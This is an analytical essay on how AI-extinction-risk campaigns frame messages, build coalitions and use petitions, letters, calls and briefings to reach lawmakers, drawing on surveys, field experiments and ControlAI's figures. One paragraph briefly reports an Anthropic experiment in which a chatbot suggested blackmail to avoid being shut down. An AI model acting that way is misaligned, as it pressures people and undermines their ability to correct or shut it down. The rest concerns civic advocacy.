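Some people who worry about extinction advise against talking to the public about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise against it because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The paper, written mainly by staff of the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group that specialises in public communication, recommends talking about jobs and children instead.

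To test this, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

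This method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many of the 18, if any, would persuade someone to sign a petition. People were also predicting their own behaviour, which they do badly. In their focus groups, the researchers also found a problem with the winning theme. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

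The claim that people recoil from talk of death has weaker support than the ranking. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory behind it, using 89 samples whose messages contained the word "death", and none held. That doesn't settle the matter for AI, because people warned about extinction can't protect themselves individually the way smokers warned about lung cancer can.

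Climate campaigners have already tried replacing a distant danger with a closer one by presenting climate change as a threat to health. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a 2026 review, reports that people in studies without random assignment became more willing to take part in climate advocacy after seeing health messages, but that randomised trials, which are better evidence, generally found no difference. An AI campaign that switches from extinction to jobs may therefore gain less than the ranking implies.

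Critics such as Luccioni and LaCroix worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. Distraction could still happen in a legislature near the end of its session, when it has time for fewer issues.

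Long conversations about extinction may also work better than short messages. In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections for about 50. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

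The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so the median could only move in large jumps. The average rose by six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

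The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Kestin and Soares also measured beliefs on a single evening, so their results don't show whether the newcomers still held their new views in April or had written to anyone.

Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who lead ControlAI, think campaigners have been too timid about extinction. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), they say that most lawmakers they meet have never heard the risk explained plainly, and that one honest conversation often wins them over. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from the same lack of public pressure that people heard the warnings and ignored them. The September 2026 polls fit either view, because most Americans said they were worried about human survival but few put AI first when voting.

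The two approaches may suit different occasions. A fifteen-second advertisement has to interest someone who was watching something else, and mentioning their children's chatbot might do that better than mentioning superintelligence. At an hour-long meeting, people have time to hear an unfamiliar argument and object to it. A group that uses both approaches should say so from the start, since a parent could reasonably feel tricked if she joins to protect her daughter from chatbots and learns a month later that the real subject is extinction.

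### A narrow demand or a broad one

A campaign can be narrow or broad in its reasons and, separately, in its demands. ControlAI is narrow in both. It talks only about extinction and wants a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI also has one main demand, but it welcomes anyone who accepts that demand, whatever their worry about AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is broad in both, with a list of priorities that more than 40 organisations endorsed for very different reasons.

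ControlAI argues that a country that joined a ban would give up economic and military advantages, so its officials would look for a measure that required smaller sacrifices. Miotti and colleagues think that only people who understand that survival is at stake would refuse a half-measure, while someone who merely dislikes AI might be satisfied with a law against deepfakes. They believe that vague dislike can even do harm, because it leads to unfocused laws that don't stop anyone from building superintelligence. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes in its first year, but now counts it as a failure if staff spend time on subjects such as job losses.

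The drawback is that people must accept one of the most disputed claims about AI before they can join. A narrow message can also come with a broad demand. More than 110 British lawmakers have supported ControlAI's campaign statement, which mentions extinction and says that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. But it calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and doesn't mention a ban, so a lawmaker could sign it and later vote for the kind of half-measure that ControlAI fears. Miotti and colleagues would reply that the statement is a step towards a ban, since each signature makes it easier for the next lawmaker to speak about extinction.

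PauseAI's approach lets more people take part. A nurse who fears errors in hospitals, an illustrator who has lost work and a programmer who fears extinction can all ask the same representative for the same thing, which is easier to answer than three separate complaints. But a pause on more capable systems would do little for the illustrator, whose clients already use existing ones, and she might leave the campaign if the government offered her compensation. A pause is also more than many worried people want, since respondents to Quinnipiac's poll chose slowing AI down more often than stopping it.

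The coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* lists the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders among the individuals who endorsed the declaration. Unions and churches already have members, money and access to lawmakers, any of which an AI group would need years to build alone. Allies on the right could also help keep the issue from becoming a purely liberal cause.

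Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that governments could later use rules written for chatbots, and the inspectors hired to enforce them, to regulate more dangerous systems. For example, after a child's suicide, a legislature might require companies to test chatbots before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm.

But the coalition may stop too early. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that lawmakers could respond with age limits or parental controls and consider the matter closed. Partners who joined to get those rules might then leave, because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, they don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The declaration's broad wording makes this hard to foresee, since almost anyone can support the heading "Keeping Humans In Charge" without revealing which bill they would vote for. Still, a group can evidently join a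 coalition and keep its own message, as ControlAI and PauseAI did when they signed the declaration.

AI campaigns lack people who already attend public meetings about AI, and an alliance with opponents of data centres would bring them in. These opponents usually want only to stop or move a building, though, so an alliance makes most sense when one demand serves both groups. For example, residents might ask a company to disclose what it will use a site for, which would also help a regulator that wants to know where companies train their largest systems. The AI group can support the residents' right to a hearing without repeating claims about water or electricity that it hasn't checked.

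Advocates of narrow demands and advocates of broad ones both cite the environmental movement as evidence. Miotti and colleagues blame its lack of focus for its opposition to nuclear power, which could have cut emissions. Trippenbach and colleagues admire how it combined air quality, biodiversity and energy security into a lasting political agenda. American climate campaigners have tried both a narrow demand and a broad one, and neither has clearly won.

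Citizens' Climate Lobby chose a narrow demand: the government should charge fossil fuel companies a fee for the carbon in their fuels and return the money to households in equal shares. Congress has never passed such a fee. The best argument for the proposal is that it fits in one bill and can appeal to conservatives, since it relies on markets and the government keeps almost none of the money. Critics reply that drivers see the cost every time they buy petrol, while few organised groups gain enough from the fee to fight for it.

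The Green New Deal, which the Sunrise Movement promoted, was much broader. The 2019 resolution in Congress combined a rapid move to clean energy with guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. Its supporters argued that the promise of jobs might draw people who would never march for a tax, and that unions would not back a transition that left their members unemployed. A counterargument is that opponents could attack whichever part was least popular. When Senate Republicans forced a vote that March, 57 senators opposed taking up the resolution, none supported it, and most Democrats voted "present".

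Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022. It relied on subsidies for clean energy and had no general carbon fee, so it was closer in spirit to the Green New Deal than to a carbon fee plan, though it left out most of the Green New Deal's social programmes. No Republican voted for it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its tax credits early.

Washington State, where voters rejected two carbon pricing measures two years apart, offers a closer comparison. The first, in 2016, was a carbon tax that would have returned the money through cuts to other taxes. Several environmental, labour and racial justice groups refused to support it, partly because it raised nothing for clean energy or poorer communities, and it won about 41% of the vote. In 2018, many of those groups supported a carbon fee that would have paid for such projects. Oil companies spent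 around $30 million against it, and it won about 43%. The broader coalition may have added a couple of points, but the gain may also reflect the different election year.

Climate history may be a poor guide to the value of half-measures on AI. Halving emissions would prevent a good deal of warming, but if ControlAI is right about superintelligence, a law that only delays it by six months would leave everyone in the same danger. People who believe this have good reason to make a single demand and refuse to weaken it. Seeking allies and compromising is reasonable for those who think tests and audits would catch a dangerous system, or at least give governments some practice.

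Demands that fall short of a pause can still be hard to win. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and submit to audits. Several leading AI companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. This defeat convinced some advocates that they might as well ask for a pause. Others noticed that Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later.

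A campaign should ask possible partners whether they would still support the bill if their own problem went away. Partners who say no can still be useful, but the campaign should plan for them to leave.

### Writing the warning

Suppose a volunteer drafts this post for a local AI safety group:

> AI will kill everyone within five years, and the companies know it. Share this before it's too late!

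The post claims a certainty that nobody has, sets a deadline that may pass, and asks for something that has no obvious connection with preventing the disaster. Here is another version, with an invented senator and bill:

> Some of the scientists who invented today's AI methods warn that a system far more capable than people could escape our control and kill us. Other experts think this is very unlikely, and nobody can calculate the odds reliably. On 12 May our state senate votes on a bill to require AI companies to let independent experts test their most powerful systems before release. Senator Diaz is undecided. If you live in her district, please email her this week and ask her to vote yes. Tests won't remove the danger, but they could reveal a serious problem in time to stop a release. Her office has received only eleven emails about the bill, so twenty more would stand out.

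The first two sentences describe the threat and how uncertain it is. The reader then learns whom to write to, what to ask for and when. The last two sentences explain why the effort could matter. Both are necessary because a reader might think the bill is excellent but her email pointless, or expect the senator to listen but think the bill is useless.

If Senator Diaz had already announced how she would vote, the explanation would no longer be true, and the group would need to ask for something else rather than improve the wording.

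The first version might well get more shares, as the doom message did in the 63-country experiment. To find out which version produces more emails, the group could send each to a random half of its mailing list.

Exaggeration can attract attention. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, told fellow creators about a video that had initially flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder" and the video reached 10 million views. He had found a basis for the new word in Anthropic's paper. But some viewers who clicked to see a murder and found a laboratory test will have trusted the next warning less, and the view count doesn't measure that loss of trust.

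A campaign that exaggerates can lose people in other ways too. Doubters may become less willing to support a policy, as they did in the climate experiment. Believers may come to doubt that emails help, as Ruth might have after the second talk. And if the volunteer's five years pass without a catastrophe, opponents will keep quoting the post for years.

False reassurance also fails, but less noticeably. Suppose the volunteer, told to be less gloomy, writes, "Sign our petition and we'll make sure AI stays safe." Readers who believe this have no reason to do anything else, because someone has promised to take care of it. Those who sign and later see no change may decide that petitions are useless, as Owen decided about letters after his two form replies. A more honest post would say what the signatures are for, such as getting a meeting with Senator Diaz, and promise to tell everyone who signed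 whether she agreed.

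## Petitions, letters and calls as a first action

Campaigns usually start by asking worried people to sign a petition or send a message to a lawmaker. Either takes a few minutes and doesn't require talking to a stranger. Whether it achieves anything depends largely on who receives it and whether that person has to respond.

### What a signature triggers

According to UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*, any British citizen or UK resident can start a petition on the UK Parliament's petitions website. The petition goes online once five people have supported it and staff have checked it. At 10,000 signatures, the government has to reply. At 100,000, a committee of up to 11 backbench MPs considers the petition for a debate, and MPs nearly always debate it unless they have debated the subject recently or are about to.

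Neither the reply nor the debate commits the government to anything. In April 2026, for example, the government answered the petition "Stop the Chagos Deal" by saying the deal was vital for defence, as UK Government and Parliament's *Petitions* page shows. Campaigners tend to overlook the committee's other powers. It can press ministers for action, question the petitioner in person or ask another committee to look into the subject.

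The committee ignores petitions on other websites, however many people sign them. Staff reject any petition that duplicates an open one, so two groups with the same demand have to share one petition. They also reject requests for action outside the government's responsibility. A petition to "make OpenAI stop" would probably be rejected, while one asking ministers to negotiate an international ban should be accepted.

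Parliament doesn't give organisers the email addresses of people who sign their petitions, so a group can't ask those people to do anything else. A petition on the group's own website collects the addresses but doesn't entitle anyone to a reply. American campaigners mostly have only the second kind, because Congress has no system comparable to Parliament's.

### How few petitions get anywhere

*Petition Growth and Success Rates* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) tracked 8,326 petitions on an earlier Downing Street website, where the government promised a reply to petitions that reached 500 signatures. Only 6% reached that threshold. Of the 534 that did, 230 reached it on the day they opened, and the median time to reach it was two days.

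The same researchers then followed 19,789 petitions over 18 months on the website that replaced it, which had the current thresholds, and recorded signatures every hour (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013, *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*). Half the petitions received only one signature, 0.7% reached 10,000, and 0.1%, or about twenty, reached 100,000. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had received an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

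They described this growth with a simple model, in which each signature brings in more signatures during the next hour:

$$N(t+1) = N(t)\,(1 + \mu\, r(t))$$

Here *N(t)* is the number of signatures *t* hours after the launch, *μ* is the petition's appeal, and *r(t)* measures how readily people on the platform still share petitions of that age. Suppose *μ* is 0.5 and *r* starts at 1 (both numbers are invented). In the first hour, 100 signatures become 150. The researchers found that *r* falls to about a thousandth within ten hours, when 10,000 signatures would grow by only five in the next hour. They concluded that a petition's success or failure is virtually decided after a day.

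Popular causes would start quickly whatever the organiser did, so their fast starts are not evidence that a big push on the first day will rescue a weak petition. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes a better test of cause and effect, in which Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues randomly varied whether 400 petitions on Change.org displayed 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Petitions that displayed more signatures went on to attract more, but the effect was modest. Lining up fifty supporters before the launch is therefore worth an evening's work, though it won't make a dull petition popular.

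People also seem to lose interest once a petition passes a threshold. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) found that signature counts departed from their usual pattern at 10,000, which earns only a government reply, and at 100,000. This may be because petitioners stop campaigning or because other people assume the petition has succeeded.

A petition's size doesn't determine its outcome either. Hale and colleagues report that officials admitted, off the record, that a petition against road pricing helped defeat the policy. In 2019, about six million people signed a petition to cancel Brexit, a record for the parliamentary site, but Britain left the European Union ten months later. A government can drop an unpopular proposal much more easily than reverse a referendum. AI campaigners might do better with a petition about one clause of a bill that ministers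 are still undecided about.

### Open letters

An open letter's influence depends more on who signs it than on how many people do. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for the conditional prohibition described earlier. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The institute also invited the public to sign, and more than 100,000 people did.

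The statement got worldwide news coverage for a few days. A year later, no government had enacted the prohibition and the leading companies were still building more capable systems. The statement wasn't addressed to a particular official and set no date, so no one was obliged to answer the signatories.

ControlAI's experience with the 2023 statement on extinction risk suggests that advocates can use such statements to show that the worry isn't confined to cranks. Miotti and colleagues say the statement has helped them greatly, and their own campaign statement for lawmakers begins by citing it. But they also say that most lawmakers they met had never heard of it, and that politicians aren't impressed by someone who signed something once, since a person who expected everyone to die would presumably mention it more often.

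Hinton's name helps with that, but a member of the public who signs after 100,000 others adds almost nothing. An ordinary person's signature is useful mainly if the institute later asks them to do something else.

### What an office does with a message

In a congressional office, an intern or junior aide usually deals with the mail. Software checks whether the writer lives in the district, groups identical messages, and records the subject and the writer's position. Everyone in a group gets the same reply. The member may see only a weekly tally, such as 40 for a bill and 12 against. Staff treat calls similarly, noting each caller's name, address and position. Offices often disregard messages from outside the district.

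Members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, according to research cited in *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post includes a guess that the number may now be closer to 3,000.

Most people don't contact their member of Congress in a given year, though. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) told a House committee that 22% of adults in his survey said they had done so in the past year. He thought the true share was about one in seven, because people exaggerate their civic virtue. Among those who hadn't, more than 40% believed that members don't care about their concerns, and more than 47% found contacting an office too difficult or time-consuming. A ready-made email makes contact easier but doesn't address the belief that members don't care.

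A form letter takes almost no effort to send and contains no information about the district, so congressional staff learn little from it about how strongly the writer feels or how an issue affects constituents. Neblo notes that easily sent digital messages can seem less authentic to staff. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, has surveyed staff about this for years. Its *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* reports a "clear trend" of identical emails losing effect. The title overstates the evidence, because the new research is a survey of junior staff.

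In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 94% of staff said constituents' visits have "some" or "a lot" of influence on an undecided lawmaker. The figure for individualised emails was 92%, according to Justice Roundtable, which quotes the same research. These numbers are popular in campaign guides but are weak evidence, because people who work for elected officials are unlikely to tell a researcher that voters don't matter. The staff were also describing a hypothetical lawmaker, and "some" influence might mean very little. *Writing Your Representatives* mentions that lobbyists say policymakers listen to them more than to constituents, so both groups' answers may reflect what they want to believe.

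Staff members' answers about what they don't receive are more useful, because they are less tempted to flatter when giving them. In the same surveys, 91% said it would help to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% frequently got that information. Personal stories would help 79%, but only 18% frequently got them. A nurse who describes how her local hospital uses AI is giving staff the kind of information they rarely get.

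The evidence from a survey of state legislators is less favorable to mass campaigns. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) found that the number of messages had no effect on how legislators responded on prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. Its explanation is that a large number of emails used to be evidence of hard work but no longer is. These results also rely on legislators' own reports, but politeness can't easily explain them.

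Citing a study can make a message harder to dismiss. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) describes a survey experiment in which Bergan and two colleagues showed local officials an email about the minimum wage from an invented constituent. Officials who disagreed with the writer thought she understood the issue less, was less sincere and was less representative of the community. When she summarised a study that supported her view, they gave her more credit for understanding the issue. Saying only that she had read a lot about it helped less. The experiment measured what officials thought of the writer, not whether they changed their minds.

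### Two experiments on votes

Better evidence comes from two field experiments in which researchers randomly chose which legislators would hear from constituents and then looked at how the legislators voted.

The first experiment took place in New Hampshire, where a coalition wanted smoke-free workplaces. Bergan randomly divided 120 of the state's more than 400 legislators into two groups, and the coalition used email software to direct its supporters' messages to only one of them. He estimated that the emails increased support by 20 percentage points on two critical votes. *Writing Your Representatives* reports an average of only three emails per legislator, but each legislator represents only about 3,000 people. With just 120 legislators, chance could easily produce a gap of ten points, so the true effect may be much smaller than 20.

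The second experiment used telephone calls and covered all 148 members of the Michigan legislature. In 2011, a health coalition was campaigning for a state law to make schools adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 of these calls, or none (Bergan, 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

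Whether a legislator got 22 calls or 65 made no detectable difference. Bergan argues that state legislators seldom hear from anyone about most bills, so a handful of calls is enough to get their attention. If he is right, a campaign with 65 willing callers in one district and none in the next two would be more effective if its callers were spread across all three.

Neither experiment involved Congress or a famous issue, and Bergan expects smaller effects where an issue is well publicised and the parties have taken sides. A state bill on AI audits might resemble the anti-bullying bill in some ways, since the subject isn't yet identified with either party. But the anti-bullying bill didn't threaten any large industry's business, while legislators considering an AI bill may also hear from wealthy companies.

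*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate how many messages it would take to change the outcome of a vote: 17,000 for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for Congress. These are guesses based on two campaigns. They also assume that each extra message adds about the same amount of influence, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that 65 calls had no more effect than 22. The gap between the two numbers is more believable than either number, and it suggests that messages are better spent on state bills.

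### How many people write when asked

The *action rate* is the share of people who do what they are asked to do. The best benchmark for emails to lawmakers comes from the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit. In 2019, it emailed a random four-fifths of 119,362 supporters whose MPs hadn't backed one, asking them to write to their MPs. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, found that 3.4% did so, compared with 0.1% of those who got no email. That came to about 3,344 extra messages for 346 MPs, or an average of nearly ten each.

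Some of the emails added that time was short, or that the supporter's own MP disagreed with them. On average, neither addition helped, but past donors wrote more often when they learned that their MP disagreed with them. Baron, Foos and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops* that what mattered was being asked and having an easy way to write.

Larger changes to an email can have a greater effect. Magee describes an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han with 3,750 members of a health-care group. Of those sent a standard email, 3.7% signed a pledge. The share rose to 8.9% when the email mentioned the member's past contact with the group, and to 11.0% when it quoted the member's words from an earlier survey.

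By contrast, adding fear reduced petition signing in experiments by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline, which Magee also describes. They emailed 101,451 people about climate change. An extra paragraph about the threat to the food supply reduced the number of people who signed a petition by 15%, and one about the threat to the reader's own health reduced it by 13%, even though both shifted opinion in favour of action on climate change. Levine and Kline think that people who have just been reminded of what they might lose become less generous with their time. This is awkward for AI campaigns, which usually put the threat in the first line and the request in the last.

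### ControlAI's numbers

Miotti and colleagues report that ControlAI has about 180,000 email subscribers and that 30,000 people have used its tools to send lawmakers more than 200,000 messages. When the group emails its subscribers asking them to write to lawmakers, about 2% do so. That is a respectable rate, though below the 3.4% that People's Vote achieved during a national crisis.

The 30,000 people are a better measure of the campaign's size than the 200,000 messages. Each person has sent about seven messages on average, and an American who writes once to her representative and both senators sends three. Miotti (2026) counted more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain up to January. Both counts of people are rounded, but much of the growth since then may have come from the same people writing again.

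If all 180,000 subscribers were American and spread evenly across the country, a request to all of them would produce 3,600 messages, or about 8 for each of the 435 House districts. An office that receives 1,000 to 3,000 contacts a week would hardly notice them. ControlAI thinks it could reach 2 million supporters with a budget of $50 million a year. At the same 2% action rate, they would send 40,000 messages, or about 92 per district. An aide would probably notice 92 messages about superintelligence in one week, although they would still be less than a tenth of the office's contacts.

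Miotti and colleagues plan to target selected states, but concentrating on a few important districts doesn't increase the number of messages each member receives, because a group can't move its subscribers. If it asks only those in one swing district to write, the member still gets 8 messages, because only about 400 subscribers live there. The group would need 5,000 subscribers in the district to send her 100 messages.

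Targeting therefore has to begin with recruitment. Suppose a group can afford to recruit 20,000 new subscribers. They would add less than one message per district if they were spread across the country, but 100 per district if they all lived in four districts whose representatives sit on the relevant committee. The group would have to choose those districts before buying advertisements or booking halls, which is hard if most of its supporters arrive through YouTube.

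It takes fewer messages to influence a state legislator, but a mailing list still usually has too few subscribers in the district. If 2% of subscribers act, sending three emails to a New Hampshire legislator takes 150 subscribers among her 3,000 constituents, or one in twenty, and very few causes have that many. The Michigan coalition avoided this problem by paying a firm to phone people who weren't on any list.

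### Whether easy actions lead to harder ones

Experiments support two opposing views of petitions. Many organisers defend them as a first step towards greater involvement. Critics call them "slacktivism" and suspect that people who sign feel they have done enough.

The classic evidence that a small first action makes people more likely to take a larger one is a 1966 study by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, who asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with nearly half of those who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful two weeks earlier. Psychologists call this the *foot-in-the-door effect*, and the usual explanation is that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as people who help. Later studies have found much smaller effects on average.

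Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza, in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), found that people who made a small gesture of support in private went on to give more than those who made it in public. In one experiment, they offered people a free poppy before Remembrance Day, either to wear or in an envelope, and then asked for a donation. People given the poppy in an envelope donated more than those wearing it, who donated no more than people who hadn't been offered one. The researchers argue that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one makes people think about whether they care. When people were prompted to consider how their own values matched the cause, the public gesture no longer led to less support than the private one.

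Other results are just as mixed. Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh (2013) found that people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity afterwards. Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein (2015) found that small online actions made people less willing to take part offline, apparently because they felt they had already contributed to the group.

Most of these experiments measured responses to a second request, usually for money or a little time, made minutes or days after the first. None followed petition signers for a year to see who became an organiser. Surveys often find that people who sign things online also march more, but this doesn't show that signing leads to marching, since keen people are more likely to do both.

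ControlAI's own figures give a rough idea of how many people go on to do more. 30,000 people have written to lawmakers, about 2,000 supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks, and dozens have come to trial events. Even if all 2,000 started by writing to lawmakers, only about one writer in fifteen has agreed to the weekly tasks. Attendance at the events is a poor measure of willingness, because there were few of them and most supporters presumably lived too far away.

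Signing a petition probably won't put people off harder work, but it won't lead them to it unless the organiser makes the next request, preferably soon. Kristofferson and colleagues' results suggest making that request before inviting people to post on social media about signing, or at least asking them why the issue matters to them before they post.

### Choosing the first action

Suppose the group from the earlier example has 300 supporters in Senator Diaz's district and nine days until the vote. A petition would waste most of that time. The group should ask for emails and calls from the district, and accept fewer of them if they are better. It could supply two sentences about the bill and leave the opening blank, with a prompt such as "How does AI affect your work or your family?" Some people will give up when they have to write the opening themselves. Supporters with only two minutes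 can still send the standard text, which is better than nothing if the office has heard from only eleven people.

If Diaz's position were already fixed, the supporters might write to an undecided colleague, but only letters from people who live in that colleague's district would count for much. If no bill existed, a petition would be a reasonable way to find out who cares and where they live. The group should then ask for a postcode and say openly that it plans to get in touch again. Collecting addresses is a legitimate purpose for a petition, because the campaign will need people to contact when a vote comes up.

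A petition, letter or call becomes a problem as a first action when the organiser tells people they are influencing a decision but nobody is in a position to be influenced. Warning signs include a petition addressed to "world leaders", a petition with no closing date, a form that sends the same text to every lawmaker in the country, and a thank-you page that immediately asks for money without explaining where the signature will go. Another is a group that can say how many people have signed but not how many live in any particular district.

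Owen, who gave up on letters after two form replies, would want to know what happened to his signature. A petition isn't ready to launch until the group has decided who will deliver it, on what date, and when everyone who signed will hear the answer, even if it is no.

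## Reaching lawmakers, elections and citizens' assemblies

An aide can answer a letter with a form reply, as Owen found, but a lawmaker who agrees to a meeting has to respond to the people in the room. Citizens' Climate Lobby trains volunteers to meet their own elected representatives, while ControlAI sends paid staff to brief any lawmaker who will see them.

### Volunteers with one request

Marshall Saunders, a Californian real estate broker, founded Citizens' Climate Lobby in 2007. He borrowed its method from RESULTS, an anti-poverty group that had been training ordinary people to lobby since the 1980s. Citizens' Climate Lobby now has several hundred local chapters, and each tries to build a lasting relationship with its own members of Congress.

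Before a meeting, the volunteers read up on the member's record and divide the jobs. One person leads, one watches the clock, one makes the request and one takes notes, a job a shy newcomer can start with. They begin by thanking the member for something specific, even if they dislike most of that member's votes. Then they ask for one main thing, usually support for a named bill, and listen to the answer. Afterwards they send any information they promised, and they come back some months later.

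At the group's largest conferences in Washington, more than a thousand volunteers have visited around 500 congressional offices in a day or two. But its main bill, the carbon fee, has never reached a vote in either chamber. The version introduced in 2019 gained more than 80 co-sponsors in the House, only one of them a Republican. The group has done better with smaller requests, such as lobbying for a bill to help farmers earn money by storing carbon, which Congress passed in 2022 as part of a spending package.

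The volunteers' politeness got them into Republican offices for more than a decade, but it didn't overcome the party's opposition to anything resembling a tax. The same method might work better on AI while neither party has a settled position.

### Staff briefings and a public statement

ControlAI started cold-calling British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts among them. In a typical briefing, its staff explain what superintelligence is and why it might cause human extinction, then ask the lawmaker to publicly support a short campaign statement. Miotti and colleagues compare the process to a sales funnel, and staff can track how many lawmakers have given their support.

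ControlAI's longest list of supporters is in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) reports that the group had 125 supporters there by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and that about three employees did this work. The total was still "more than 125" at the end of July, when Ahmed interviewed the campaign's leading supporter in the House of Lords for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026).

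In Canada, one employee, Samuel Buteau, has done most of the briefings. Writing as Ishual (2026) in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, he says that by late November he had briefed more than 135 MPs and senators, nearly a third of parliament, and that more than 40 parliamentarians publicly supported the Canadian statement.

The American and German figures are less impressive. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff combined since mid-2025. An earlier breakdown by Miotti and colleagues listed 18 members of Congress met in person, about 3% of Congress, and more than 90 offices. Miotti gave only a combined figure for Germany and Canada, more than 100 lawmakers by March 2026. Canada alone accounted for 89 in a count from about the same time, so the German number was probably small.

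ControlAI's best-known claim is that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. lgonza reports a rate of 48.5%, which excludes lawmakers who supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed without one. This is a fair way to count, but it also excludes lawmakers who ignored the invitation, who were presumably less sympathetic. The rate would probably fall if ControlAI briefed the rest of Parliament.

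The two statements also make different demands. The British one asks for binding regulation. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* describes the Canadian one as asking for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with a "trust but verify" system of checks. Even if every Canadian supporter signed because of a briefing, the rate there would be about 30%. The stronger demand may have put some people off, although the two parliaments differ in many other ways.

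lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Zero Hour, a small group with a climate and nature bill, needed about five and a half years to recruit 246. The comparison comes from members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and shares some of its staff. They declare this conflict of interest openly, but they also chose the comparison campaigns and judged how hard each one's task had been.

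### What happened in Parliament

British parliamentarians now discuss superintelligence regularly. ControlAI lists two House of Lords debates among the results of its work. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban.

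In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI also drafted this bill, which included new criminal offences and a duty on the government to seek a worldwide ban.

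Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused but left room for narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's next stage for 13 November, but backbench bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

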